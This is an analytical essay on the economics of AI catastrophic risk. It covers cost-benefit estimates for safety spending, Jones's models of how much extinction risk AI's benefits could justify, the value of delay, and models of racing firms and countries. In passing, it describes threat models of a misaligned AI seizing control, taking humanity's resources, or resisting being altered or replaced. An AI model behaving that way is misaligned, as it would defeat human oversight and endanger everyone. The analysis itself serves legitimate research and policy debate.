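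Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American specialists to assess 11 kinds of measures, and the specialists had limited optimism about how feasible these were. For ordinary disasters, *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites a review by Mechler in which measures to reduce risk typically returned about four dollars for every dollar spent. That figure may not carry over to AI, because engineers have long records of floods and storms and can see whether a flood barrier holds.

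### A $400 billion package against catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley apply standard cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 1.85 percent per decade.

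They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. The package therefore saves

0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500 lives

on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation then used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at once while the benefits arrive after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the benefits to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to people already alive.

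They consider a reduction of 0.5 points more likely. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Most of these assumptions are cautious, but the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is hard to check. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds consistent with what we know about ours, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower a 1 percent risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of Shulman and Thornley's figure. The two analyses use similar values of life, so they disagree almost entirely about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

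The package is also mainly about pandemics. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs, more than 90 percent is for biological threats and no more than $10 billion is for AI. Shulman and Thornley argue for the pandemic measures without guessing at the risk of extinction. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century and may cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering its yearly probability by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. There is no comparable record for AI. On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000, but whether it would lower the risk that much is again a matter of judgement.

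Other countries would benefit too. A measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone on these assumptions, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### What safety is worth and what to spend

Growiec and Prettner ask how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to eliminate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Their model covers more possibilities than Jones's, since AI may go wrong long after it arrives, and economic growth may accelerate enormously if it doesn't. They find that the planner would pay a great deal, even with utility functions that would lead the planner to accept a sizeable extinction risk for growth.

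They conclude that current AI safety efforts are insufficient. That may well be true, but a high WTP alone doesn't show it. Their planner is paying for complete safety, which nobody knows how to provide. A patient might give $100,000 for a cure but nothing for a treatment that doesn't work. WTP sets an upper limit on sensible spending, and the right amount within it depends on what each further dollar achieves. Even an effective measure may cost far less than people would pay for it, as airbags do.

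Another objection is that governments could save lives more cheaply elsewhere. If AI safety cost $10 million per life saved, a measure as cheap as airbags would save about eight times as many people for the same money. A country can fund both if each is worth more than the consumption it displaces. With a fixed budget, though, it should first fund the measures that are cheapest per life saved.

Shulman and Thornley's package does fairly well on this test if it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would cost about $2.2 million for each American life saved, or $80,000 for each life saved worldwide. It does less well at the values health economists often use for a year of healthy life. At $100,000, the benefits to Americans are about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a common threshold for medical treatments, the whole package would fail on the cautious assumptions,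 although Shulman and Thornley think many of its parts would pass.

In an October 2025 forum thread, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), one commenter suggests that Jones isn't trying to rank good causes. On this reading, he uses the official VSL, counts only American lives and looks only 20 years ahead because officials already accept arguments of that kind. This seems a fair description of the paper, but someone dividing a limited budget would still need a ranking of causes.

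### Gans's doubts

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, objects that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development drastically. He thinks this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, spending on safety research would achieve little, and safety would mainly require people to give up benefits of AI.

Gans may be underrating research. Shulman and Thornley recommend funding work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and on understanding what happens inside them. Nobody has shown that such work will succeed with a superintelligent system, but even a small chance of success would justify spending a few billion dollars on it. One reason to slow AI development is to give this research more time, so the two are not separate options. Jones lists them together in his slides, along with concentrating on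 narrower systems, such as AI for medical research.

Gans also doubts the danger itself. He takes the standard argument to be that a superintelligent AI would kill people because they threatened its existence. He replies that if the AI is so valuable that nobody will slow it down, nobody will threaten it, so it has no reason to kill anyone.

This answers only one version of the argument. In Growiec and Prettner's account, an AI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity by taking the energy and materials people need, even if it saw no one as a threat. People may also want to alter a valuable system or replace it with a better one, and the system might resist that as much as being switched off. Jones's paper also covers deliberate misuse, such as someone using AI to design a deadly virus. Gans himself thinks misuse deserves more attention.

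AI safety measures may also benefit a country even if they don't prevent extinction. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries well prepared for AI accidents, misuse and disruption could do better in the long run than a country that developed the most advanced systems first. Those benefits would offset some of the cost of safety measures that also lower the risk of extinction, so the break-even figures above would be lower still.

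### What the world actually spends

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* puts worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020, when companies were spending billions on making AI more capable. This is the most usable figure for actual spending, though it comes second-hand from an earlier version of Growiec and Prettner's paper. Spending has almost certainly grown since 2020, but there appears to be no sound recent total.

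Part of the difficulty is deciding which spending to include. Much of what AI companies count as safety work, such as stopping a chatbot from insulting customers, has little to do with extinction. Public funding raises the same question. The US National Science Foundation's programme of AI safety grants, which Shulman and Thornley call a promising step, was worth $20 million. FAS's *Trust Issues* finds that about 6 percent of the foundation's wider funding for trustworthy AI went to making systems robust and about 2 percent to making them interpretable. Both kinds of work could help prevent a catastrophe, but much of this research has more ordinary aims.

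Jones's $100 billion is 2,000 times the 2020 figure, and still 100 times current spending if the world now spends $1 billion a year. A field that grew a hundredfold in a few years would run short of good researchers and promising projects long before it ran out of money, so the results of the first billion would be a poor guide to those of the hundredth. The decision for now is whether to spend the next billion, and the exact VSL matters much less to that decision than finding projects likely to work.

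## Models of how much extinction risk AI's benefits could justify

A country can also deal with a dangerous technology by not using it. In the 2023 paper, Jones asks when that is the right choice. In his simplest model, each year an AI runs, it raises consumption at a rate *g* and has a probability δ of killing everyone. People decide in advance how many years to run it. They face the whole risk at once and, if they survive, live at the higher level of consumption from then on.

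Another year of running the AI adds *g* percent to consumption. It also adds a risk δ of losing everything, and a year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption, where *v* is the life-year ratio. The extra year is worth it as long as δ × *v* is less than *g*, so people should run the AI until

*v*(*c*) = *g* ÷ δ

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out because they scale the gains and the losses equally.

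Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the long-run American rate, at an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, a figure he says he made up. Growth divided by risk is then 10. The life-year ratio is 6 today, but it rises as people get richer, and they should stop using AI when it reaches 10. Gamma determines how soon that happens.

| Gamma | Life-year ratio when consumption is *c* times today's | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of running | Total extinction risk |
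|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log *c* | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7*c* − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

People with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. For comparison, American GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below 6, so nobody should start the AI, whatever gamma is. Under log utility, doubling the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent therefore cuts the best running time from 40 years to zero. A higher VSL can have the same effect. At $16 million, a year of life would be worth ten times a year's consumption, and people would refuse the AI even at a 1 percent risk.

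The economist Justin Wolfers restates the 40-year gamble in Platypus Economics. His survivors are 45 times richer, compared with 55 times in Jones's version, because he compounds growth once a year and Jones compounds it continuously. He compares utility that has a ceiling to eating pizza, where the first slice keeps you alive and the fifth adds little.

People with different incomes would also disagree about whether to run the same AI. With gamma at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a life-year ratio of 2.5 and would want to run the AI with the 2 percent yearly risk for a while, though the average American would refuse to run it at all.

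### A single gamble

Jones's second model is closer to the choice people usually have in mind. Society either adopts AI permanently or never uses it, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The risk cutoff is the highest one-time risk at which adoption is still worthwhile. Jones calculates it for two cases: one in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and a "singularity", which in his model gives everyone infinite consumption at once.

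| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

These cutoffs come from the 2023 working paper. Jones revised the model before *The AI Dilemma* appeared in a journal in 2024, so the decimals shouldn't carry much weight. The pattern is the same in SIEPR's May 2024 article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, which quotes him as saying that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4 percent to "25 percent or even more".

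With gamma at 2, infinite consumption is worth a risk of only 7.1 percent, because utility can rise only from 6 to its ceiling of 7, making each year just a sixth better. A commenter on the forum thread *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* observes that people with such preferences don't care much about enormously wonderful futures, and so won't accept much risk to reach them.

The calculation itself is short. Jones discounts the future at 2 percent a year, half of it for mortality and half for impatience net of births. A constant utility of 7 for ever is then worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350. At today's consumption, people fall short of the ceiling by 1, and with gamma at 2 the shortfall shrinks at the rate at which consumption grows. The present value of the shortfall is 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 25 with ordinary growth and 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with 10 percent growth. The future is therefore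 worth 325 without AI, 341.7 with fast growth and 350 with infinite consumption. The cutoffs are

1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 = 4.9%

1 − 325 ÷ 350 = 7.1%

For infinite consumption, Jones's formula with gamma at 2 and these growth and discount rates reduces to

cutoff = 1 ÷ (1 + *v*) × ½

The first fraction is today's shortfall as a share of the best possible life, which is one seventh when *v* is 6. The factor of one half appears because ordinary growth would eventually deliver half of the benefit anyway.

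This makes it easy to see what the VSL does. Halving it to $5 million halves the life-year ratio to 3, and the cutoff for infinite consumption becomes 1/4 × 1/2 = 12.5 percent. Doubling it makes the ratio 12 and the cutoff 1/13 × 1/2 = 3.8 percent. Applying the same changes to the other cases gives:

| VSL | Life-year ratio | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
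| $5 million | 3 | 8.7% | 12.5% | 32% |
| $10 million | 6 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| $20 million | 12 | 2.6% | 3.8% | 27% |

With the ratio of 15 implied by HHS's value for a year of life, the first two cutoffs would be 2.1 and 3.1 percent. Uncertainty about the VSL therefore changes the acceptable risk by a factor of three or four when AI only raises consumption, but hardly changes it when AI also lengthens lives.

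Jones's first model also assumes that consumption doesn't grow while the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post that borrows Jones's title, adds 2 percent growth without AI. In one of his cases the best running time drops from 37 years to 15, and in another the AI is no longer worth using at all. Ordinary growth weakens the case for AI both by reducing what AI adds and by making the future that extinction would destroy more valuable. With gamma at 2 and the values above, one year of running the AI adds about 2 units to a future worth 325, while a 1 percent extinction risk reduces its expected value by 3.25. Without ordinary growth, the best running time was four and a half years.

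All of these figures also assume that everyone's consumption rises together. In a follow-up post, Platypus Economics argues that without intervention, most of AI's gains would go to whoever owns the scarce inputs, which could be very few people. If everyone bore the risk but only a tenth of the population got the 10 percent growth, while the rest stayed at 2 percent, the cutoff with gamma at 2 would fall from 4.9 percent to about 0.5 percent.

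### Longer lives

Medical progress has such a large effect on the acceptable risk because the ceiling on utility doesn't limit its benefits. More consumption, such as a fourth television, adds little to a life that is already good, while another good year adds a full year's utility. Jones describes extinction risk and lower mortality as "in the same units".

In Jones's baseline, AI cuts the yearly chance of death from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which lowers the total discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. A constant stream of good years is then worth 1 ÷ 0.015 = 67 years instead of 50. A 25 percent risk of losing all 67 leaves 50 in expectation, the same as without AI. The cutoff is therefore at least 25 percent even if AI adds nothing to consumption. The value of a year of life cancels out because the gain and the loss are both measured in years. Jones's 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence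 and Economic Growth*, also use 25 percent as a round figure for the risk people would take to halve mortality.

Discounting the future less makes people more cautious if AI brings no medical gains, because extinction would destroy more that they care about. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls to 3.1 percent with gamma at 2 and to 0.9 percent with gamma at 3. If AI also halves mortality, discounting less makes people more willing to take the risk, and both cutoffs rise to 91 percent. The total discount rate is then 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so a constant stream of good years is worth 182 years without AI and 2,000 with it. Gambling on the 2,000 is therefore better than keeping the 182 until the risk of extinction reaches about nine tenths.

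Most of those 2,000 years would be lived by people who don't exist yet. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die each year, the population grows permanently faster. He argues that this matters little and offers a second example, in which the number of births each year stays the same and AI doubles how long people live. The population then doubles once and stops growing. A planner who adds up everyone's utility without discounting would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent, which is still very high but well below the earlier 91 percent.

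Jones's welfare formula includes births and deaths only as the difference between them. If people who expected to live longer had fewer children, and the birth rate fell by half a percentage point along with the death rate, every cutoff would return to its value without medical gains. With gamma at 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff would be 4.9 percent instead of 29 percent. The same number of people would be alive each year at the same level of consumption, and the planner places no value on each of them living longer. But a person who cares only about her own life and discounts her future at 1 percent a year would accept the 29 percent risk whatever happened to births. The large cutoffs for medical progress are therefore best understood as the risks living people might accept for themselves. They are a much less secure guide to what risks are acceptable on behalf of future generations.

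Halving mortality also does more in the model than it would do in a hospital. Everyone in the model has the same 1 percent chance of dying each year, whatever their age, so they expect to live another 100 years, and halving the chance makes it 200. Among real adults, the death rate roughly doubles with every eight years of age. Halving it at all ages would add only about eight years to a life. For a 40-year-old who expects 40 more years, that means 48 instead, and the most she should risk for it, without discounting and leaving consumption aside, is

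1 − 40 ÷ 48 = 17%

AI's benefits could justify the 25 to 30 percent extinction risk in Jones's model only if AI slowed ageing itself, rather than just curing some of the diseases that kill old people.

In the second model, faster growth and lower mortality begin on the day society adopts AI. If everyone took the risk now but the benefits began 20 years later, the cutoff with gamma at 2 and growth at 10 percent would fall from 4.9 to 2.3 percent without medical gains, and from 29 to 21 percent with them. Many of today's elderly would bear the risk but die before the benefits began.

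### Testing gamma against the VSL

When AI's only benefit is higher consumption, moving gamma from 1 to 2 changes the cutoff more than doubling or halving the VSL does. Jones favours values above 1, partly because a gamma of 1 or less makes any risk short of certain extinction acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. Growiec and Prettner add that most estimates of how much individuals dislike risk imply a gamma above 1.

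The VSL provides a further test, because gamma also determines how fast the VSL rises as people get richer. In Jones's utility function, the value of a year of life in dollars is *u*(*c*) ÷ *u*′(*c*). When consumption rises by 1 percent, this value rises by

gamma + 1 ÷ *v*

percent. With *v* at 6, the elasticity is about 1.2 for log utility, 2.2 for a gamma of 2, and 3.2 for a gamma of 3. Jones doesn't compare these with measured elasticities, but the comparison is unfavourable to a gamma of 2, since the estimates from wages and travel run from about 0.5 to 1.8. The formula can also be turned round to find the gamma, and hence the cutoff, that goes with a given elasticity:

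| Elasticity of the VSL | Gamma | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 80% | 100% |
| 1.2 | about 1 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 14% | 25% |
| 1.77 | 1.6 | 8.6% | 14% |
| 2.2 | 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3.2 | 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

An elasticity of 1.0, the usual rule of thumb, would justify a level of risk that few people would defend. The life-year ratio would never rise from 6 to 10, so under Jones's first rule people should keep running the AI with the 1 percent yearly risk until it caused extinction.

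The table doesn't show that such risks are acceptable. The elasticities come from people no richer than today's Americans, while the models concern people who may be 50 times richer. The curvature of utility may vary over that range, and there are signs that it does. With gamma at 2 and a VSL of $10 million, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*, which is negative for anyone consuming less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. The model implies that these people would be better off dead. Many millions of people live on less than that and take trouble to stay alive, so a gamma of 2 can't describe the poor, even if it describes the very rich.

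New goods might explain part of the gap. Suppose gamma is 2 when the available goods stay fixed. If people could spend their growing incomes only on the goods of 1940, an extra dollar would soon be worth much less to them, and their VSL would rise steeply. Because they could also buy new goods such as jet travel and air conditioning, an extra dollar stayed more useful and the VSL rose more slowly. This could reconcile a gamma of 2 with Costa and Kahn's long-run elasticity of about 1.5.

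But it can't explain the low elasticities found among people living at the same time. A roofer and a surgeon in the same city have the same goods available to them. If gamma were 2 for those goods, the surgeon's VSL should exceed the roofer's by far more than the wage studies suggest. Poor measurement of lifetime income more likely explains these low elasticities.

If new goods account for the long-run gap, the lower gamma is right for AI, provided that AI invents new goods as quickly, relative to growth, as people did in the twentieth century. The cutoff for 10 percent growth would then be nearer 14 percent than 5 percent. If AI mainly made existing goods cheaper, 5 percent would be more reasonable. Either way, the low cutoffs depend on a judgement about how good life can become at incomes nobody has experienced, and the VSL provides very little evidence about that.

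### A planner who would refuse

Growiec and Prettner reach much stricter conclusions with a similar utility function. Their planner compares a world in which humans stay in charge, with growth of 1.75 percent a year and no risk of extinction from AI, with one in which AI takes over and growth is much faster. In the case they consider realistic, gamma is 1.5, the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year, and AI raises growth to 30 percent a year. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would build the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

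In some cases the planner would not build the AI at all. In one, the AI starts out with good goals, but they may go wrong 50 years later and can't then be corrected. With gamma at 2 and a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction, the planner refuses however unlikely the later failure is, because the immediate risk alone is too high. In another case, the yearly risk of extinction grows with the economy, in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. The planner then refuses at a gamma of 1.5 or 2 unless the link is practically zero.

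The gap between 0.28 percent and Jones's cutoffs comes mostly from different values of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption instead of fitting their utility function to the VSL. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. The 47,000 looks like a figure in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. With gamma at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, rather than 6 times, which corresponds to a VSL of around $700 million.

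Setting the life-year ratio to 6 and keeping the rest of the realistic case unchanged raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. With gamma at 2, it rises from roughly 0.001 percent to 8 percent. What people pay for their own safety therefore does not support the planner's near-total refusal of one-off risks. A planner could still have good reasons, based on something other than those payments, to value humanity's survival far more than their sum.

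The result for a growing risk depends less on the value of life. If the yearly risk keeps rising with consumption and nobody acts to reduce it, extinction is eventually certain, and faster growth brings it closer. In the model, refusing AI avoids this completely, because a world run by humans is assumed to have no extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner consider adding other risks, such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that these are several orders of magnitude smaller than the risk from a misaligned AI, so removing them would be a poor reason to accept that risk.

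### Growth through a dangerous period

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell view the link between growth and risk differently. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, consumption raises the risk of extinction and spending on safety lowers it. As Jones summarises it, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on reducing them.

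Avoiding extinction depends on the same feature of utility that makes Jones's cutoffs low. With gamma above 1, people value another year of life more relative to another purchase as they grow richer, so they devote a rising share of income to safety. The yearly risk rises at first, then falls, in what Growiec and Prettner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In the later version by Aschenbrenner and Trammell, humanity avoids extinction only if the share of output it consumes shrinks towards zero fast enough. Growiec and Prettner's AI with fixed goals never makes that adjustment, so the danger in their model only grows.

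If extinction risk falls once people are rich enough, faster growth can make extinction less likely by getting them there sooner. Suppose humanity faces a yearly extinction risk of 0.5 percent until incomes have quadrupled, and none afterwards. At 2 percent growth, that takes 69 years and the total risk is 29 percent. At 10 percent growth, it takes 14 years and the total risk is 7 percent. Speeding up growth by that much would justify a one-off extinction risk from AI of up to 24 percent, even if people placed no value on the extra consumption.

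The example assumes that danger accumulates with time spent at a given level of wealth. That is true of some dangers, such as a standing risk of nuclear war, but others come with each new technology. If inventing everything between today's income and four times today's income carries a total risk of 29 percent, doing it in 14 years doesn't make it safer, and it leaves less time to prepare for each invention. An AI that might seize control as soon as it is capable enough is one of these dangers. Faster growth would fund better defences against a later pandemic, but it would not help anyone survive the AI's arrival.

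## What the figures imply for racing ahead or slowing down

The one-time cutoffs in Jones's model come from comparing a world with advanced AI to a world that never gets it. But if a government or company slows down, AI will usually still arrive, either a little later or built by somebody else. Racing brings AI's benefits sooner and may secure a larger share of them. Those gains are worth much less than AI itself, so they justify much less risk.

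Jones remarks at the end of his 2023 paper that delaying AI may be best while the risk can still fall, and that calculations like his apply once it can't fall further. He doesn't quantify the losses from delay. The calculation below uses only his parameters, but it is not his.

### The price of a year's delay

With gamma at 2 and a life-year ratio of 6, a year of life has a utility of 6 today and can never exceed 7. Suppose AI would bring infinite consumption on the day it arrived. Each year of waiting then costs 7 − 6 = 1 unit of utility, which is worth one year's present consumption, or about $40,000 per person. At Jones's total discount rate of 2 percent, which includes mortality, the future that people would put at risk is worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350 units. Getting AI a year sooner therefore justifies an added extinction risk of at most

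1 ÷ 350 ≈ 0.3%

The cutoff for the same AI compared with no AI at all was 7.1 percent. It is 25 times as high because never having AI would mean losing 25 units instead of 1.

If AI also halves mortality, the discount rate falls to 1.5 percent once it arrives, and the future is worth 7 ÷ 0.015 = 467 units. People who wait a year still lose 1 unit of utility from lower consumption. They also face an extra 0.5 percent chance of dying during that year, which costs 0.5% × 467 = 2.3 units. The total is 3.3 units, so

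3.3 ÷ 467 ≈ 0.7%

The table shows how the price changes with one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Added risk that one year sooner justifies |
|---|---|
| Jones's parameters, infinite consumption | 0.29% |
| AI raises growth to 10% instead | 0.20% |
| VSL of $5 million | 0.50% |
| VSL of $20 million | 0.15% |
| Gamma of 1.33 | 0.67% |
| Total discount rate of 0.55% | 0.08% |
| AI also halves mortality | 0.71% |

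At Jones's discount rate of 2 percent a year, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay can't exceed 2 percentage points, however large AI's benefits are, because waiting a year loses at most 2 percent of the future's value. The required reduction is smaller if AI is already dangerous, since waiting postpones the danger along with the benefits. If AI carries a 5 percent risk either way, the required reduction falls from 0.29 to 0.19 percentage points.

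In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for an "extra year or two". On Jones's parameters, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by about 0.3 percentage points, and a two-year delay if it lowers the risk by a little over 0.5 points. If AI would halve mortality, the required reductions are 0.7 and 1.4 points. Amodei has put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. If the extinction risk started at 10 percent and AI would bring the same medical gains, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if safety work lowered the risk to 9 percent.

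For someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, the same request is much harder to justify. If the medical gains are counted, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk to about 0.3 percent to be worthwhile, and a two-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely. Much of the disagreement about slowing down could therefore come from different estimates of the risk, even among people who place the same value on a life.

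Racing may also affect who gets the benefits. Suppose the winner gets infinite consumption and the loser gets only 10 percent growth. Winning is then worth 350 − 342 = 8 units more than losing, enough to justify a risk of about 2.4 percent. If the loser got nothing from AI, the cutoff would return to 7.1 percent. But the world as a whole gains nothing when two equal countries swap places, so the benefit of winning rather than losing can justify a risk only from one country's point of view.

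### Bostrom on timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gets a much higher price for delay by counting years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to launch it, an immediate launch raises life expectancy as long as the extinction risk is below

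1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97%

If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets people wait. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and calculates the delay that gives people alive today the most expected years of life. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
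|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and research progresses at a moderate rate. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens many of the delays. With a 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent progress a year, for example, the best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years.

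Bostrom's assumptions also imply a loss from delay. In a year of waiting, each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying and missing 1,400 years of life, an expected loss of 35 years. Subtracting the year lived while waiting leaves a net loss of 34 years out of 1,400, or 2.4 percent. That is more than three times the 0.7 percent from Jones's parameters. If AI added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would give 0.8 percent, so nearly all of the gap comes from the assumption that people will live for 1,400 years. The VSL doesn't measure the value of such a life, because it is estimated from people who expected to live a few more decades.

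The acceptable added risk also varies with age. On Bostrom's assumptions, someone with ten years left should accept almost 10 percentage points of added risk to get AI a year sooner, while someone with 60 years left should accept only 1.6. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want AI earlier than people who are young and comfortable, but they may not agree. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

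Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and this matters more than any of his other choices. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay of a few years would harm them very little. Anyone who gives them much weight will accept much less than a 2.4 percent risk of extinction to avoid delay.

In a further model, Bostrom assumes that safety research is most productive just after a system with general human-level abilities exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He assumes that they reduce the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three to four months, and at 25 percent for the following year. If such a system existed today, the best pause before deploying it would be about four months if the initial risk were 5 percent, and 16 months if it were 20 percent. His advice is to reach such a system quickly and then pause before deploying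 it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on the rates of progress, which he assumed and nobody has measured.

He also considers safety tests that a dangerous system often fails. Developers can then launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk at launch. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent.

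### Who bears the loss

A 1 percent extinction risk to 340 million Americans means 3.4 million expected deaths. At $10 million each, the expected loss is $34 trillion. A company that creates the risk bears very little of that loss. Suppose it is worth $1 trillion and has 5,000 employees. A 1 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $10 billion for its shareholders, and the risk to its employees' lives adds $0.5 billion. The total is about 1/3,200 of the loss to Americans. Racing would be worth the risk to the company if it raised the company's value by just over 1 percent.

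The people who run an AI company would die too in a catastrophe, which should make them more careful than a factory owner whose smoke drifts over someone else's town, but it may not make them careful enough. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. One reason is that each of them will die of old age anyway, while humanity can wait. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because someone who would otherwise have held back might launch a slightly safer system.

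A national calculation leaves out deaths in other countries. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so the $34 trillion is about 1/24 of the worldwide loss if every life is given the same dollar value, including in poorer countries. Leaving out the other deaths distorts the decision when a country keeps the benefits of developing AI faster but spreads the risk to everyone. It wouldn't matter if every country shared the benefits and the risk in the same proportions, because population drops out of Jones's formula.

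Suppose two countries can each get AI a year sooner by racing. The earlier arrival is worth 0.3 points of extinction risk to the country that races, and each country's racing adds 0.2 points to the risk that both face. Measured in points of risk, one country's net gain is:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0 | −0.2 |
| Country races | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Racing leaves the country 0.1 points better off whatever the rival does. But if both race, both end up worse off than if both had waited.

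### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition reduces safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

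A team that takes a little less care is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Each team cuts safety until these effects balance. When capability and safety matter equally to the score, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
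| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When two teams have full enmity and no information, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, the same as if both took every precaution. Cutting precautions therefore adds a 50 percent chance of disaster without improving either team's odds. These percentages follow from an assumed trade-off between safety and speed, so they aren't forecasts. The more useful result is that risk falls when teams mind losing less, and usually when there are fewer teams.

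In the model, teams are also safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. This may not carry over to a longer race in which firms can respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. It is hard for a firm to reward a rival for slowing down if it can't see how fast the rival is going.

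*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at each moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and it would end both firms' profits permanently. Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour restraint. But even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, both firms may race. The firms care only about their profits, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

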